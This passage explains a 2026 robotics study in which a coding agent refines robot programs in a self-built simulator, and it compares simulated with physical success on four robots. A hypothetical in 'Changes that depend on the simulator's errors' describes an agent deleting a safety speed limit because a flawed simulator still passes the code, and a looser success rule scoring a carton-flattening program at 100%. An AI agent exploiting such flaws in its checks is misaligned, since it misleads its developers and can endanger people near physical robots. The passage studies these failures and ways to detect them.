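The correction also applies only to the program that ran in the paired trials. For example, an edit that makes the robot push harder may work in a simulator with unrealistic contact forces but fail on the physical robot. The old correction would then be too small, so the tester needs new paired trials.

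### From one demonstration to four robots

*RESET* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds its own simulator for a task, improves the code there and runs the result on physical robots. It works as follows:

1. A two-armed robot called xTrainer performs the task once while cameras and sensors record it.
2. Software rebuilds the scene in simulation from the first image and derives a rule for success from the final one. A person confirms the rule.
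3. The system replays the recorded movements in the rebuilt scene. If the gripper closes on empty air where it really picked up an apple, something is wrong. A second check compares the outlines of the objects with the recorded images.
4. A coding agent runs its program on 20 practice layouts, finds the earliest step that failed and revises the code. The system keeps a revision only if it succeeds more often on 20 other layouts.
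5. After two to eight rounds, the program is frozen. It takes a final test on 50 new layouts, then runs on the physical robot without edits or a language model.

The program can read only what a physical robot could measure, such as camera images and joint positions, so it cannot learn to depend on the simulator's hidden data. Deriving the success rule from the demonstration also prevented a scoring error. A looser rule required only that a carton be on a box, and it gave 100% to a program that knocked the carton flat. The stricter rule required the carton to stand upright, so the same program scored 0%.

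Three other robots practised in the same rebuilt scenes without a demonstration of their own. Sun and colleagues then ran ten physical trials per task, with objects placed by hand.

| Robot | Simulated success | Physical success |
|---|---|---|
| xTrainer, eight tasks | 97% | 73 of 80 (91%) |
| Dual-arm Franka, eight tasks | 96% | 76 of 80 (95%) |
| ARX LIFT2, eight tasks | 80% | 61 of 80 (76%) |
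| Unitree G1, four tasks | 84% | 13 of 40 (33%) |

In total, 223 of 280 physical trials (80%) succeeded. Simulation predicted the average success rate of the first three robots to within about six percentage points, but it was far off for the G1, a humanoid. The G1's balance controller shifts its body whenever the arms move, but the simulation had fixed the lower body in place. The G1's cup-stacking program succeeded in all 50 simulated tests but in only three of ten physical trials. Running more trials in the same simulation would have made the wrong prediction look more certain without correcting it.

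For two of the robots, Sun and colleagues also recreated the layout of every physical trial in simulation and ran the same program there. The simulated and physical outcomes matched in 95% of trials on xTrainer and 90% on LIFT2. The LIFT2 result is stronger evidence, because a simulator that always predicted success would have matched only 76% of its trials, compared with 91% of xTrainer's. Given the published counts, the simulator must have reproduced at least 3 of xTrainer's 7 failures and at least 11 of LIFT2's 19.

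These results are much better evidence of transfer than a simulated score alone, but they cover a narrow range of conditions. The tasks involved rigid objects, drawers and sweeping, not cloth or thrown objects. Ten trials per task are too few to reveal wear or rare failures, and nobody reached into the workspace during a run.

### Changes that depend on the simulator's errors

A simulator's errors matter more when an agent uses it to choose changes to its own code. Suppose simulated bowls never slip, however fast the arm moves. An agent trying to reduce task time might delete the speed limit for bowls held by the rim, and the new code would pass every simulated test. Held-out layouts would not expose the mistake because they use the same friction model. More trials would not expose it either, because the program is not passing by luck.

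*Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) points out that even small differences between simulation and reality can make it hard to turn a rising simulated score into physical improvement. It uses many automatically generated scenes so that a program can't as easily adapt to a few of them. This helps with errors that vary from scene to scene, but not with errors that all the scenes share.

To study the problem, Sun and colleagues deliberately added errors to their rebuilt scenes. In one scene, the table was two centimetres too low. The agent's first program for stacking cups happened to release them at the right height for that table and succeeded in 98% of practice runs, so the agent found almost nothing to fix. In the correct scene, the programs from three repetitions succeeded only 18% to 20% of the time, compared with 96% after practice there.

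The same error did not always have the same effect. When the agent practised with cups 20% too large, three repetitions produced programs that succeeded in 8%, 82% and 100% of tests in the correct scene. The original program had succeeded in 18%, so practice made it worse in one repetition. In other cases, practice in a faulty scene did no harm, often because the agent wrote code that measured the objects instead of relying on fixed distances. But the "correct" scene was also a simulation, so these experiments cover only errors that the researchers thought to add.

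The replay and outline checks detected 13 of the 16 errors in size or table height that broke a working program, but none of the errors in mass or friction. The checks compare several reconstructions of the same scene, so they could miss an error that appears in every reconstruction.

Sun and colleagues had the agent practise in four versions of the scene with different values for mass and friction. This raised the success rate from 10% to 100% when the robot had to pass a mug three times as heavy from one arm to the other. It did not help with a drawer three times as heavy, which the robot never managed to open and fill.

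Physical trials are the only direct check on simulator errors that nobody has thought to vary. Developers can run them on a frozen version from time to time and compare the physical gain with the simulated one. If simulated success has risen from 60% to 80% and physical success has not changed, the accepted changes probably depend on the simulator. Detecting a real rise of that size would take about 82 physical trials per version, or nearly 14 hours of robot time for both versions. Developers could do this before a release, but not after every edit.
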